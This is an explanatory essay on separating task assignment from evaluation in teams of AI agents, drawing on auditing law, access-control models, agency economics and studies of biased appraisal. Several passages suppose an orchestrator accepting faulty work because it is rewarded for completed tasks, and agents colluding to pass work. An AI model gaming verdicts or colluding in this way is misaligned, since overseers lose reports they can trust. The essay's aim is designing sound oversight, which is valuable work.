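# Separating task assignment from evaluation in organisations run by AI agents

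## Which powers does the rule separate, and where does it come from?

Separation of duties is an internal control rule that no single party may hold all the powers needed to complete and approve a sensitive task. Banks and accountants apply it to payments, auditors apply it to themselves, and computer scientists have built it into systems that control access to records. The usual aim is to make fraud harder and mistakes easier to catch. *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) gives a common example. An employee who can both create and approve purchase orders can approve a phony one and keep the money. If two employees hold these powers separately, the same theft requires a conspiracy, which is much more likely to be discovered.

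Under a narrower form of the rule, whoever assigns a piece of work should not also decide whether the result is good enough, because judging the work partly means judging the decision to assign it in that form and to that worker. This now matters in practice for automated organisations, which are standing groups of AI agents with different roles that do work people would otherwise divide among themselves. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can take actions, such as editing files or running commands, as well as produce text. If one program coordinates all the others, the simplest design is to have it judge their work too.

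### One task and six powers

A small automated software team might have an orchestrator that coordinates the other agents, two coding agents (A and B), and an evaluator that decides whether finished work is acceptable. Writers on AI also call the evaluator a judge, verifier, grader or critic. A company asks the team to let customers download their invoices as PDF files. The orchestrator assigns agent A the server code that produces the file and agent B the web page with the download button.

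Consider agent A's task alone. At least six powers bear on it:

1. Assigning the task: deciding that this piece of work exists, where it starts and stops, and that A does it.
2. Setting the acceptance criteria, the written conditions that the work must meet. One might be that the total on the PDF equals the total in the company's database.
3. Doing the task.
4. Choosing the evaluator: deciding which agent or person will judge the code, and whether to replace that judge later.
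5. Giving the verdict, a recorded decision to accept or reject.
6. Acting on the verdict: putting accepted code into the product, sending rejected code back to A, giving the job to B, or overruling the evaluator.

The last three powers can easily be held by different agents, though people tend to group them together as "review". An evaluator's rejection has little effect if the orchestrator can release the code anyway, or can keep calling in new evaluators until one accepts it.

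In an office, habit and job descriptions spread these powers over several people without anybody planning it. An agent team has no such habits, and a single program can hold all six powers, so the designer has to decide who or what holds each one. The harness, the ordinary software that gives the AI models their tools, permissions and turns, can hold some of them. For instance, a short script in the harness could release whatever the evaluator accepts and nothing else, so no agent on the team would hold the sixth power.

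### Worker from evaluator, assigner from evaluator

The literature often conflates two separations. The first separates the worker, which carries out the task, from the evaluator. In banks, where this is called maker–checker, one employee enters a payment and a second must confirm it before any money moves. In the software team, it means that agent A does not approve its own code. The second separates the assigner, which divides up the work and decides who does each task, from the evaluator. In the software team, the assigner is the orchestrator.

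A team can easily have maker–checker without separating the assigner from the evaluator. Suppose the orchestrator's description of agent A's task omits the fact that some customers pay in euros. Agent A follows the description exactly, and every invoice comes out in dollars. If the orchestrator then evaluates the code, the team satisfies maker–checker, since one party wrote the code and another judged it. But the orchestrator compares the code with the same incomplete description and finds that they match. Even if the fault came to light and the code were rejected, the orchestrator would still decide whether A's work or its own assignment was to blame.

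Auditors have a word for this trouble, self-review. In the broad sense it means judging an outcome that depends on one's own earlier decision. Agent A reviews itself when it approves its own code, and the orchestrator reviews itself when it approves A's code. An evaluator with no part in the assignment has no earlier decision at stake. (Why a stake of that kind should bend a verdict is a matter for economics and psychology, and whether it does so in AI agents is a matter for experiment.)

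The choice of evaluator adds a further condition. The table sets out four ways of judging agent A's code.

| Who gives the verdict | Worker apart from evaluator? | Assigner apart from evaluator? | Choice of evaluator out of the assigner's hands? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, on the orchestrator's instruction | No | Yes | No |
| The orchestrator | Yes | No | No |
| An evaluator that the orchestrator picks | Yes | Yes | No |
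| An evaluator that a person or a fixed rule in the harness picks | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Accountants and auditors

The rule's earliest source is bookkeeping. Accountants divide a transaction into authorising it, holding the money or goods (custody) and recording it, and they give these jobs to different people. A cashier who also keeps the ledger can take cash and then alter the entry that would have shown it missing. Many accountants add a fourth job, reconciliation, which means comparing the records with what is in the till or the warehouse. Authorisation is the closest of these jobs to assigning a task, and reconciliation is the closest to evaluating it, so bookkeeping already had a crude separation of assigner from evaluator. But that separation was aimed at theft, and the problem in the software team is closer to that of a manager who authorises a foolish but honest purchase.

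Internal auditors, who check the controls of the organisation that employs them, come nearer to it. Standard 2.2 of the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) requires them not to assess specific activities for which they were previously responsible. The Institute presumes that an auditor's objectivity is impaired if the auditor was responsible for the activity within the previous 12 months. Responsibility is a wider test than authorship, so someone who ran the payroll department last spring may not audit it this winter, even if they never entered a payslip. Applied to the software team, the test would bar the orchestrator as well as agent A from evaluating the work.

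The same standard covers a case that maker–checker misses. The head of internal audit (the "chief audit executive") sometimes runs another function, such as risk management. Sending a junior auditor to examine that function would separate the auditor from the work, but the junior would still answer to the person who runs it. So the Institute of Internal Auditors requires an independent party from outside the audit function to oversee the engagement. In its guidance on pay, the Institute reasons similarly that an auditor's objectivity may suffer if the auditor's pay and appraisal depend mainly on surveys of the managers under review.

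The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after several large corporate failures, sets a comparable rule for the external auditor, who vouches for a company's accounts to investors. Section 78j–1 of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* makes the audit committee of a listed company's board directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor. The auditor reports directly to that committee, which also settles disagreements between the auditor and management over financial reporting. The committee's members are directors of the company, but they may not accept consulting or advisory fees from it or otherwise be affiliated with it or its subsidiaries.

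The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, then had to turn the statute into listing rules. The SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003) explain why management should not choose the auditor. The auditor may come to see management as an employer with the power to hire, fire and set pay, and may then lack the incentive to raise concerns. The committee must therefore also be able to dismiss the auditor and have the final say over fees and terms.

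That argument applies only partly to an AI evaluator, which draws no salary. But a selection effect could do similar damage even if evaluators have no motive to be lenient. If an orchestrator keeps lenient evaluators and replaces strict ones, the verdicts drift towards acceptance without any evaluator changing its standards.

Both separations appear in this section of the U.S. Code. Besides the rule on appointment, it separates worker from evaluator by barring an audit firm from doing the client's bookkeeping or performing management functions for it during the audit. The appointment rule still allows shareholders to vote on the auditor where a company's governing law or documents provide for it. When the SEC asked whether audit committees should also be in charge of the internal auditor, most commenters did not support a mandate, and the SEC did not adopt one. The law moved one decision,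 the choice of outside auditor, from management to the audit committee, which is part of the company's own board but which management does not pay for other services. By analogy, the software team's evaluator could belong to the same organisation as the orchestrator, provided the orchestrator does not pick it.

### How computer security states the rule

The idea first appeared in computer science as an observation about locks. Simon and Zurko recount that in 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder listed "separation of privilege" among eight design principles for protecting information. Saltzer and Schroeder credited Roger Needham with observing that a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs only one, because no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open it.

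The version that later work builds on comes from David Clark and David Wilson. In 1987 they compared military security, which is mostly about keeping secrets, with commercial security, which is mostly about keeping records correct. A computer may hold a record that goods have arrived, but it normally has no direct way of checking that they have. As Nash and Poland set out the argument in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty*, a firm therefore checks indirectly, by dividing each operation into parts and having a different person carry out each one. A false record then needs several people to go along with it. An agent's message that a task is complete is likewise a record that the computer normally cannot check directly.

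Clark and Wilson suggested choosing at random the people who will perform an operation, so that would-be conspirators cannot count on working together. If an evaluator is drawn this way, nobody has the power to choose them. Clark and Wilson also held that whoever certifies a procedure as fit for use may not execute it. A system can check that two powers were held by different people only if it records who held each one. Simon and Zurko point out that the formal model did not record who the certifier was, so a security administrator had to remember the rule and enforce it by hand.

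The current standard wording is control AC-5 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now in its fifth revision. AC-5 requires an organisation to identify and document which duties of individuals need to be separated, and to define access to its systems so as to support that separation. The organisation chooses the duties, so it could comply without considering assigners and evaluators. The discussion under the control gives one example, which is that security staff who administer access control should not also administer audit functions. This comes close to the rule about delegation, because it keeps the people who grant powers from overseeing the checks on how others use them.

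A related control in the same catalogue, dual authorisation (or two-person control), requires two authorised individuals to approve certain commands. NIST advises organisations to consider rotating that duty to reduce the risk of collusion. Whether these controls cover AI agents is partly a matter of interpretation. The catalogue's rules on access enforcement apply to "users or processes acting on behalf of users", which includes software, but the text of AC-5 refers to individuals. Applying AC-5 to a team of agents therefore extends it slightly, by analogy.

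### Static and dynamic separation

AC-5 also does not specify how strict the separation must be. The strictest kind is static separation, which Simon and Zurko also call strong exclusion. Two roles are strongly exclusive if no one may ever hold both. Someone who creates orders could then never approve any order, even one created by someone else. A computer needs only two membership lists that do not overlap to enforce this. Simon and Zurko nevertheless judge it impractical, because people in organisations often have good reasons to act in both roles.

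Nash and Poland use a purchasing department to show the trouble with static separation. Clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them and supervisors authorise payment. Under static separation, each group keeps to its own step. But when paperwork piles up, an idle officer will normally help to enter invoices, and a supervisor may verify a complicated one. They write that an officer never verifies an invoice he entered himself, and a supervisor never authorises payment on one he verified. Under their alternative, a user may carry out a step on an item only if the user has authority for that type of step and has carried out no other step on that item. This is a form of dynamic separation, in which a party may hold both roles but never for the same piece of work.

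To enforce the rule, Nash and Poland attach a label to every item, with a space for the name of whoever performs each type of step. Before anyone acts, the system checks whether their name is already in one of the other spaces. If someone later changes the item in a way that undermines an earlier step, the system clears the name for that step, and the step has to be done again. For the software team, this means that if agent A edits its code after the evaluator has accepted it, the code has to be evaluated again.

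They also describe a workaround for lunch breaks, when the only officer in the office may be the one who entered the invoice. A colleague with authority to enter invoices re-signs the entry and takes over responsibility for it, so the first officer can verify it. This may satisfy an accountant looking for someone to hold liable, but it does much less to prevent self-review, because the officer is still checking an entry they typed. An agent team has less need for such workarounds because it can usually start another agent when it is one evaluator short. For the same reason, the complaint that static separation is too rigid has less force for an agent team than for a small office.

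"Dynamic separation" covers several rules, and whether the orchestrator may judge depends on which one applies. In the simplest variant that Simon and Zurko list, a user may belong to both roles but may not be active in both at the same time. Agent A could then write the code, leave the coding role, take up the evaluating role and approve its own work. Under another variant, history-based separation, a user may hold every role but may not perform all the actions of a business task on the same target. This rule allows an orchestrator to assign a task and judge it if A does the coding, because the orchestrator has not performed all the actions. Nash and Poland's rule would forbid this, provided the system counts assigning a task as a step performed on that task. Purchasing systems of the kind they describe had no reason to count it, because choosing which clerk handles an invoice does not by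 itself let anyone steal money.

Their paper also contains an early example of the question of who picks the evaluator. Banks used a hand-held device, the RGL250, to authenticate payment instructions, and each instruction needed approval from two officers, one from each of two fixed teams. Every day a manager decided which officers would be active. Nash and Poland report that the managers could themselves be authorising officers. Simon and Zurko say instead that the device separated the manager who chose the officers from the officers themselves, although its documentation suggested that small companies could combine the roles. In both accounts, the person who set up the day's approvals also chose the approvers.

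### The rule for the software team

For the running example the dynamic rule is as follows. For every task *t*:

- assigner(*t*) ≠ evaluator(*t*), and
- assigner(*t*) does not choose evaluator(*t*).

Maker–checker requires worker(*t*) ≠ evaluator(*t*). It is separate from the rule that assigner(*t*) ≠ evaluator(*t*), and a team can adopt either without the other. The static version of that rule is stronger. It requires assigner(*t*) ≠ evaluator(*u*) for every pair of tasks *t* and *u*, so a party that assigns any task cannot evaluate any task.

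In a team with one orchestrator, both versions of the rule bar that orchestrator from judging any task, because it assigns them all. The versions differ when there are several assigners. With two orchestrators, only the dynamic rule lets each judge tasks that the other assigned. The dynamic rule also gives the coding agents more freedom. Agent A may judge B's web page, as long as someone other than the orchestrator gave A the job of judging it. But if A passes part of its own task to a helper agent, A becomes the assigner of that part and may not judge it.

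The rule is easy to check. Following Nash and Poland's label, the harness can store four names for each task (assigner, worker, evaluator, and whoever chose the evaluator) and leave a verdict unrecorded if two names that must differ are the same. The orchestrator could still hold three of the six powers over agent A's task: assigning it, setting its acceptance criteria and acting on the verdict. It could therefore write lax criteria or release rejected code without breaking either line of the rule.

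The check also depends on what counts as one party. Simon and Zurko insist that duties be separate between users, not just between login identities, because otherwise one person with two accounts could create an order under one and approve it under the other. It is harder to decide whether two AI agents are separate parties. The orchestrator and the evaluator may have different names and instructions but run on the same underlying model, and a harness that compares their names would count them as two parties.

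## Why would the party that assigned the work judge it wrongly?

Auditors and regulators mostly assume that people judge badly when one of their own earlier decisions is at stake. Economists have tried to work out when and why this should happen. Much of their work starts from the question of who bears the consequences of a bad decision.

### Who bears the cost

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, wanted to explain why large corporations survive although the managers who run them own little of the business. They divide a decision into four steps:

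1. Initiation: someone proposes a use of the organisation's resources.
2. Ratification: someone chooses which proposals go ahead.
3. Implementation: someone carries out the chosen proposals.
4. Monitoring: someone measures how well the decision-makers performed and rewards them accordingly.

Initiation and implementation usually fall to the same people, so Fama and Jensen call the pair "decision management". They call ratification and monitoring "decision control". Residual claimants, such as shareholders, receive whatever money is left once the organisation has paid everyone else, and they bear much of the loss when a decision goes wrong. Fama and Jensen's main prediction is that where the managers of a decision bear little of that loss, the organisations that survive will assign management and control of the decision to different people. A person may still manage one decision and control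 another, as under dynamic separation of duties.

In the software team, the orchestrator initiates by splitting the invoice feature into two tasks, and the coding agents implement them. On this theory, someone else should approve the split and judge the results. But the four steps don't correspond exactly to assigning and evaluating. In the hierarchies that Fama and Jensen describe, a senior manager approves a junior's proposal and later judges how it turned out. The theory counts both steps as control, even though the manager has already backed the proposal and may be embarrassed if it fails. So the theory supports barring an orchestrator from judging work it planned, but gives much less support for barring one that only approved the coding agents' plan.

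Fama and Jensen make an exception for small organisations that are "noncomplex", meaning that one or a few people hold the detailed knowledge that decisions require. A shopkeeper who chooses the stock, sells it and decides whether it was a good buy uses knowledge that would be hard to pass on. Nobody else needs to check that judgement, because the shopkeeper bears the losses from mistakes. The drawbacks are that the owner cannot spread the risk over many investors, and the business has to choose its decision-makers partly for their wealth.

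The exception does not cover small nonprofits. In a small performing company, the artistic director may choose the performers, judge their work and make the major decisions, but a board still chooses and evaluates the director. Fama and Jensen expect this even where concentrated control would otherwise be more efficient, because the director is spending other people's donations. A software team with a single orchestrator is more like the performing company than the shop, because even if the orchestrator has all the relevant knowledge, the company that owns the system loses money if customers get wrong invoices.

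The evidence for the theory is a survey of organisational forms. Fama and Jensen find similar boards and hierarchies in corporations, large partnerships, financial mutuals (such as savings banks owned by their depositors) and universities, and infer that the separation helps such organisations survive. They know of one donor-funded nonprofit that lacks a donor board with real control, the Roman Catholic Church, and argue that the clergy's vows and specialised training partly substitute for one. If such substitutes can explain an exception, the theory is hard to refute. The theory also doesn't specify exactly what goes wrong when one party manages and controls the same decision.

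### Self-review

Self-review is the most direct answer. Suppose a manager assigns a task, the work comes back faulty, and the manager can see the fault. Rejecting the work costs the manager *c* = 3 in reputation, because it reveals a bad assignment. Accepting it costs nothing at first, but if someone later finds the fault the manager loses *L* = 10. The probability of that is *p* = 0.2. (These figures are invented and the units are arbitrary.)

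- Rejecting costs 3 for certain.
- Accepting costs *pL* = 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average.

The manager accepts work they know is faulty. An evaluator who had no part in the assignment has *c* = 0, so they lose nothing by rejecting the work but still lose 2 by accepting it, and they therefore reject it.

The manager is indifferent when *pL* = *c*, which gives a threshold of *p* = *c*/*L* = 0.3. Below it the manager passes faulty work, and above it the manager rejects. The company therefore has two remedies. It can raise the chance of detection above 0.3, for instance with spot checks, or it can remove the stake by giving the verdict to someone else. (It could also remove the stake by never holding a bad assignment against anyone, but managers would then have less reason to assign carefully.)

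Giving the evaluation to an agent with no stake in the work helps only if that agent is penalised for wrong verdicts. An evaluator who faces no penalty when a fault is later found has no reason to reject anything. If the only penalty is for accepting faulty work, the evaluator's best strategy is to reject everything, including sound work.

Self-review gets worse when the manager is unsure whether the work is faulty. Suppose the manager puts the probability of a fault at *q* and loses 3 by rejecting the work, whether or not it is faulty. The expected loss from accepting it falls to *qpL*, where *p* is the probability that a fault is detected and *L* = 10 is the manager's loss if it is. At *q* = 0.5, the detection probability above which the manager does better by rejecting doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. At *q* = 0.25, the manager does better by accepting even if detection is certain, because the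 expected loss is only 2.5.

Self-review can also go wrong when no one has a stake in the verdict. An orchestrator that overlooked customers who pay in euros when it assigned the work will find no fault in code that ignores them. A higher penalty or a better chance of detection would not change its verdict, because it is unaware of the fault.

### Favouritism

A supervisor may also pass bad work because they like the person who did it. *Favoritism in Organizations* (Prendergast and Topel, 1996) models a firm with one worker and one supervisor. The supervisor observes the worker's performance imperfectly and reports on it to management, which has its own rough measure. The worker's pay depends on both the report and that measure. The supervisor values their own pay plus η times the worker's pay, where η is positive if the supervisor likes the worker and negative if the supervisor dislikes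 the worker. Management fines the supervisor when the report differs from its own measure, and λ sets the size of the fine.

Let τ be the weight of the supervisor's report in the worker's pay. Overstating performance by *b* raises that pay by τ*b*, which is worth ητ*b* to the supervisor. It also adds ½λ*b*² to the expected fine. The supervisor does best with a bias of

*b* = ητ / λ

Bias therefore grows with the supervisor's liking for the worker and the amount of the worker's pay that depends on the report, and it shrinks as the fine rises. With η = 0.5, τ = 0.4 and λ = 0.1, the supervisor overstates performance by 2 units. If the report counts for twice as much in the worker's pay, this doubles to 4.

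In this model, management also uses the report to decide whether to keep the worker in the job or move them to one that suits them better. Prendergast and Topel prove that more favouritism leads to less productive job assignments, so a lenient verdict on one task can lead to the next one being given to the wrong worker. For example, if an orchestrator approves agent A's poor server code, A's record will make it look like the right choice for more server code.

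Management could ask for two reports, one for setting pay and one for placing the worker. In the model the worker gains nothing from placement, so the supervisor would have no reason to lie in the placement report. Prendergast and Topel doubt that this would work in practice, because real job changes affect workers' welfare and management would be tempted to use the placement report to set pay as well. Firms can instead rely more on measures that a supervisor cannot distort, such as seniority, even if these are less informative. Automated tests could serve the same purpose for code.

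When management checks the supervisor's reports against its own measure and fines the supervisor for disagreement, the supervisor shades the reports towards what management probably saw. In an earlier version of the paper, Prendergast and Topel (1993) warned that direct monitoring of supervisors can create "yes men". Something similar could happen if developers scored an AI evaluator by how often it agreed with the orchestrator.

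Prendergast and Topel argue that firms should sometimes tolerate favouritism. Supervisors enjoy having power over their subordinates' pay, and under some conditions the firm can gain by granting that power and charging for its use. This argument applies poorly to AI agents because it depends on a supervisor who values the power.

The model also does not directly show that assigners make bad evaluators. Its supervisor does not choose the worker, and the supervisor's likes and dislikes average out to zero. An assigner who picks the worker probably picks someone they think well of, which would bias them towards accepting the work. This is a plausible extension of the model, though Prendergast and Topel do not prove it. Separating the roles would then help only if the new evaluator were more neutral towards the worker.

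### Collusion between supervisor and worker

Collusion is a deal between worker and supervisor, unlike favouritism, which requires nothing from the worker. Jean Tirole modelled collusion in 1986 with a hierarchy of an owner, a supervisor and a worker. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) describes the standard form as an agreement to misrepresent what the supervisor found. The agreement is in effect a bribe, and if a false pass is worth 5 to the worker, the worker can offer the supervisor up to 5 for it. The owner must then make honesty worth more than that to the supervisor, or make less depend on the report.

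Bac and Kucuksenel extend Tirole's model to a deal made earlier, in which the worker pays the supervisor to stop checking. They find that the owner can ignore the possibility of such a deal if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost.

Angelucci and Russo (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information*, consider a harder case, in which nobody can verify the information and the worker and supervisor can make deals both before and after the work. They find that a supervisor is useful if and only if the owner appoints them before the worker acts, and that the owner should not let the supervisor control the worker's pay. By loose analogy, the software team should name its evaluator before agent A starts work, and the evaluator should not control what happens after the verdict.

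Collusion is easier when the assigner also judges the work, because the worker has to offer less for a false pass. In the numerical example, the manager loses 2 by accepting the faulty work and 3 by rejecting it, so the worker gets a false pass without offering anything. The separate evaluator expects to be 2 worse off by accepting the work than by rejecting it, so the worker would have to offer more than 2.

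### The owner who under-reports good work

Self-review and collusion lead to false acceptance, but an owner who judges the work personally may reject good work. Suppose the owner promises a bonus of 5 for good work, and only the owner can tell whether the work is good. Once the worker has finished, the owner can save 5 by calling the work poor. A worker who foresees this has little reason to work carefully.

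People who bear the financial consequences of their judgements may still judge wrongly. Prendergast and Topel note that a supervisor with a share in the worker's output would lose money through favouritism, because output would fall, but might also go back on promised wages to increase profits.

Strausz (1997), in *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship*, shows that an owner can gain by delegating monitoring to a supervisor, even when both have the same means of checking the worker. The paper assumes that only the monitor sees what the monitoring finds, and that nobody can commit in advance to monitoring. Under these assumptions, delegation lets the owner regulate incentives better and commit to a wider range of wages. Commitment may become easier because, as in the bonus example, a supervisor who does not pay the bonus saves nothing by denying that the worker earned it.

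*Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship* also covers collusion, which limits the range of wages the owner can commit to. Delegation remains profitable because it still lets the owner regulate incentives better. But an owner might also pressure the supervisor to report good work as poor. In *La collusion dans les firmes*, Vafaï points out that the standard model leaves this out, and adds collusion between owner and supervisor.

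Under-reporting probably matters little inside a company's own agent team, because the agents don't receive bonuses. It could matter a lot if the company paid an outside supplier of AI agents for each accepted task and also decided which tasks to accept.

### The case for letting the assigner judge

The assigner often knows the task best. The orchestrator in the software team has read the company's request and knows which requirements it gave to A and which to B. It may also know that the company has agreed to postpone a feature. A separate evaluator has to learn these things or judge without them.

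*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) shows what can happen when the person with the right to decide knows too little. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a boss and a subordinate must choose a project, and at first neither knows what any project is worth. The boss learns the values with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, and each can raise their own probability by working harder. The boss's preferred project is worth *B* to the boss. The subordinate's preferred project is worth α*B* to the boss on average, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely their interests agree.

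A boss who has learned the values picks the best project. A boss who has not learned them approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because a blind choice could turn out much worse. Before the cost of effort, the boss can expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

With *E* = 0.2, *e* = 0.9, α = 0.6 and *B* = 10, this comes to 2 + 4.32 = 6.32. The boss makes an informed choice 20% of the time and rubber-stamps the subordinate's proposal 72% of the time. In the remaining 8%, neither knows anything, so they do nothing. An evaluator with as little knowledge of the invoice code would have the formal right to reject it, but the orchestrator and the coding agents would in effect decide most verdicts. Aghion and Tirole also show that bosses rubber-stamp more when a decision is urgent, and that bosses with many subordinates have less attention for each.

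A well-informed boss causes a different problem in this model. The more often the boss overrules the subordinate, the less the subordinate gains from finding good projects, so the subordinate puts in less effort. Aghion and Tirole point out that ordinary monitoring has the opposite effect. Where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement or tax evasion, more checking makes people behave better. Comparing the total on a PDF with the total in the database is monitoring of this kind. Deciding whether agent B has designed a good web page is closer to choosing a project, so the argument against a powerful evaluator is stronger there.

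The assigner may not tell an evaluator everything it knows, even when asked. In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates withhold information if their interests differ enough from those of a boss who can overrule them. The assigner's knowledge is therefore hardest to get when a separate verdict is most needed. With AI agents, the harness can copy the orchestrator's messages into the evaluator's context (the text a model has before it when it answers), even if the orchestrator doesn't offer them. Those messages may also contain the orchestrator's reasons for thinking the work is fine.

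The threshold gives a rough way to compare the knowledge lost by using a separate evaluator with the bias in the assigner's verdict. Suppose that out of 100 faulty pieces of work, the assigner would recognise 90 and a separate evaluator only 60, and that both accept the work whose faults they miss. If the chance of later detection is 0.2, the assigner accepts all 100, even the 90 it recognises as faulty, while the separate evaluator rejects 60. If the chance is 0.4, the assigner has more to lose by accepting faulty work than by rejecting it, so it rejects 90, and using the separate evaluator would let through 30 more faulty pieces.

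### What could take the place of self-interest in an AI agent?

Some of these mechanisms depend more than others on motives that an orchestrator doesn't have, such as protecting a career or profiting from a bribe. Something else in the design of an agent team might have the same effect as those motives.

| Mechanism | What it needs in people | Possible equivalent in an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-review with a stake | Fear of blame for the assignment | A reward for completed tasks, an instruction to finish, or a tendency to stay consistent with its earlier decisions |
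| Self-review of an unnoticed mistake | Only the mistake | The same incomplete description in its context |
| Favouritism | Liking for the worker | A tendency to rate one agent's output higher regardless of quality |
| Collusion | Something to trade | A reward that the whole team receives when work passes |
| Under-reporting of good work | A payment to avoid | A budget that shrinks with each accepted task |

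A reward for completed tasks comes closest to the numerical example. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's behaviour and adjust the model towards whatever scores higher. If they give an orchestrator points for every task it marks as complete, it forgoes those points when it rejects a task, so the points take the place of *c*. Penalties for faults found later take the place of *pL*. If those penalties are smaller on average than the points, training will push the orchestrator towards accepting faulty work, even if it has nothing like a concern for its reputation.

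An orchestrator told to "finish every task tonight" could be biased towards accepting work even without a reward for doing so, because each rejection means another round of work. Raising the chance of detection might have no effect, because the possibility that a customer will find the fault next month affects tonight's verdict only if the orchestrator's training or instructions give it weight. Moving the verdict to an evaluator that hasn't been told to finish the tasks removes the pressure.

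The tendency to stay consistent would come from language models producing text that follows on from their context. If that context includes the orchestrator's statement that agent A was the right choice, the model may be less likely to give a verdict that contradicts it. Researchers could test for this by giving the same model the same code and acceptance criteria twice, once with a record that it assigned the task and once without. If the model accepted more faulty code with the record, it would be behaving as though it had a positive *c*.

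## What happens when human organisations separate the two?

Psychologists have compared how people rate an employee they chose with how others rate an employee with the same record. In related research, economists have tested whether it matters who picks and pays the evaluator, using pollution auditors in India, and medical researchers have studied whether evaluators judge patients differently when they know which treatment each patient received.

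### Supervisors who rate people they chose

F. David Schoorman's "Escalation bias in performance appraisals" (1988) is the closest human test of self-review. It was a field study of clerical employees in a large public-sector organisation. Supervisors who had taken part in the decision to hire or promote an employee, and had favoured it, later gave that employee higher performance ratings than supervisors who had no part in the decision. Those who had opposed the decision but were overruled gave lower ratings. Psychologists use the term escalation of commitment for the general tendency of people to go on backing a decision they have supported, even when the results are poor.

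In all three groups, the rater was someone other than the worker, so maker–checker held throughout. The groups differed only in the rater's part in choosing the worker for the job, so this is a test of separating assigner from evaluator. It covers only half of assigning, because Schoorman studied who chose the person for the job but not who defined the job.

The rule for the software team has a gap because it bars only the assigner from evaluating the work. The overruled supervisors had not made the appointment, so the same rule would let them judge it, yet their ratings shifted too. Similarly, an agent that had advised the orchestrator against giving the server code to agent A might be a poor choice to evaluate that code.

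A field study of this kind can't settle whether the ratings were biased, because the high ratings may have been accurate. A supervisor who interviewed a candidate and liked them may have been right about them, or may have given them better work and more help afterwards, so that they really did perform better.

An earlier laboratory experiment rules out both explanations. Bazerman, Beekun and Schoorman (1982) asked one group of business students to promote one of three candidates, and told another group that someone else had already made the promotion. Both groups then read two years of disappointing performance data on the promoted employee and rated them. As expected, among the 298 students, those who had made the promotion themselves gave the employee better evaluations. The experimenters supplied the data, so the employee's real ability cannot explain the gap. Part of the gap may still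 have been reasonable, because a student who picked the candidate with the most impressive file had some grounds for treating two bad years as bad luck.

Kramer and Maas (2020) used a similar set-up in *Selective Attention as a Determinant of Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluation*. Participants played managers who had recommended for or against an employee's promotion and later rated that employee from a report covering several performance measures. The paper links the bias to selective attention, meaning that raters pay more attention to some of the evidence than to the rest. If so, a longer and better report may not help much, because it also gives raters more evidence to choose from.

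Company directors face the same situation with far more money at stake. *The impact of hiring directors' choice-supportive bias and escalation of commitment* (Zorn, DeGhetto and colleagues, 2020) examined how directors who hired a chief executive decide on that person's pay and dismissal after poor performance. Under Fama and Jensen's theory, the board both hires and judges the chief executive, and escalation of commitment would be a drawback of that arrangement.

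### Auditors whom the plant does not choose

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for industrial plants with high pollution potential. The plant hired and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its air and water, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the scheme barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator decertify a firm that filed inaccurate reports. But many plants paid less for an audit than it cost to take the readings, which suggests that some auditors didn't take them.

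Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment. Their sample was all 473 plants that they judged eligible for these audits in two industrial regions. They put about half of the plants, chosen at random, under a new scheme with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
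2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900). Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same plants, without announcing their visits. Duflo and colleagues call these repeats backchecks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

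Near the end of the second year, the researchers ran backchecks in both groups to compare what auditors reported with what was coming out of the plants. In the table, "just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum, and "dust" means suspended particulate matter.

| Measure | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
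| Backcheck dust readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings that auditors wrongly put within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

The last row shows the gap between the share of readings within the limit in the audits and the share in the backchecks. The new scheme cut that gap by about 80%. Roughly three plants in ten filed no audit in a given year, and the dirtiest plants may have been the most likely not to file. When Duflo and colleagues reweighted the data to allow for missing audits, the reduction was 19 percentage points instead of 23, which is still most of the gap.

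About six months after the last audit visits, plants under the new scheme also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the difference was in water pollutants. Part of it came from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping extreme readings at the 99th percentile reduces the estimate to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions.

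The regulator's habits probably explain why. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases when readings were just over the limit, but in more than 70% when they were above ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore did most plants little harm. In the terms used for the software team, a better verdict changed behaviour only where someone with the power to act on it did so.

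The auditor and the plant were separate organisations in both groups. The old system therefore already had maker–checker, yet auditors still wrongly reported 29% of readings as within the limit. Under the new scheme, the plant no longer chose or paid its auditor. This supports the second line of the rule for the software team, that the assigner should not choose the evaluator, but only by analogy. The plant wanted a good verdict on its own conduct, whereas an orchestrator that picks an evaluator has at most an interest in how its assignment looks.

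We also can't tell how much of the improvement came from the random assignment, because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package. They did so because their sample was too small to test each change separately, and they doubt that some would work alone. Backchecks would do little if plants still chose their auditors, since a reputation for leniency would still win business. Randomly assigned auditors would still have a reason to invent readings if their pay didn't cover the cost of sampling.

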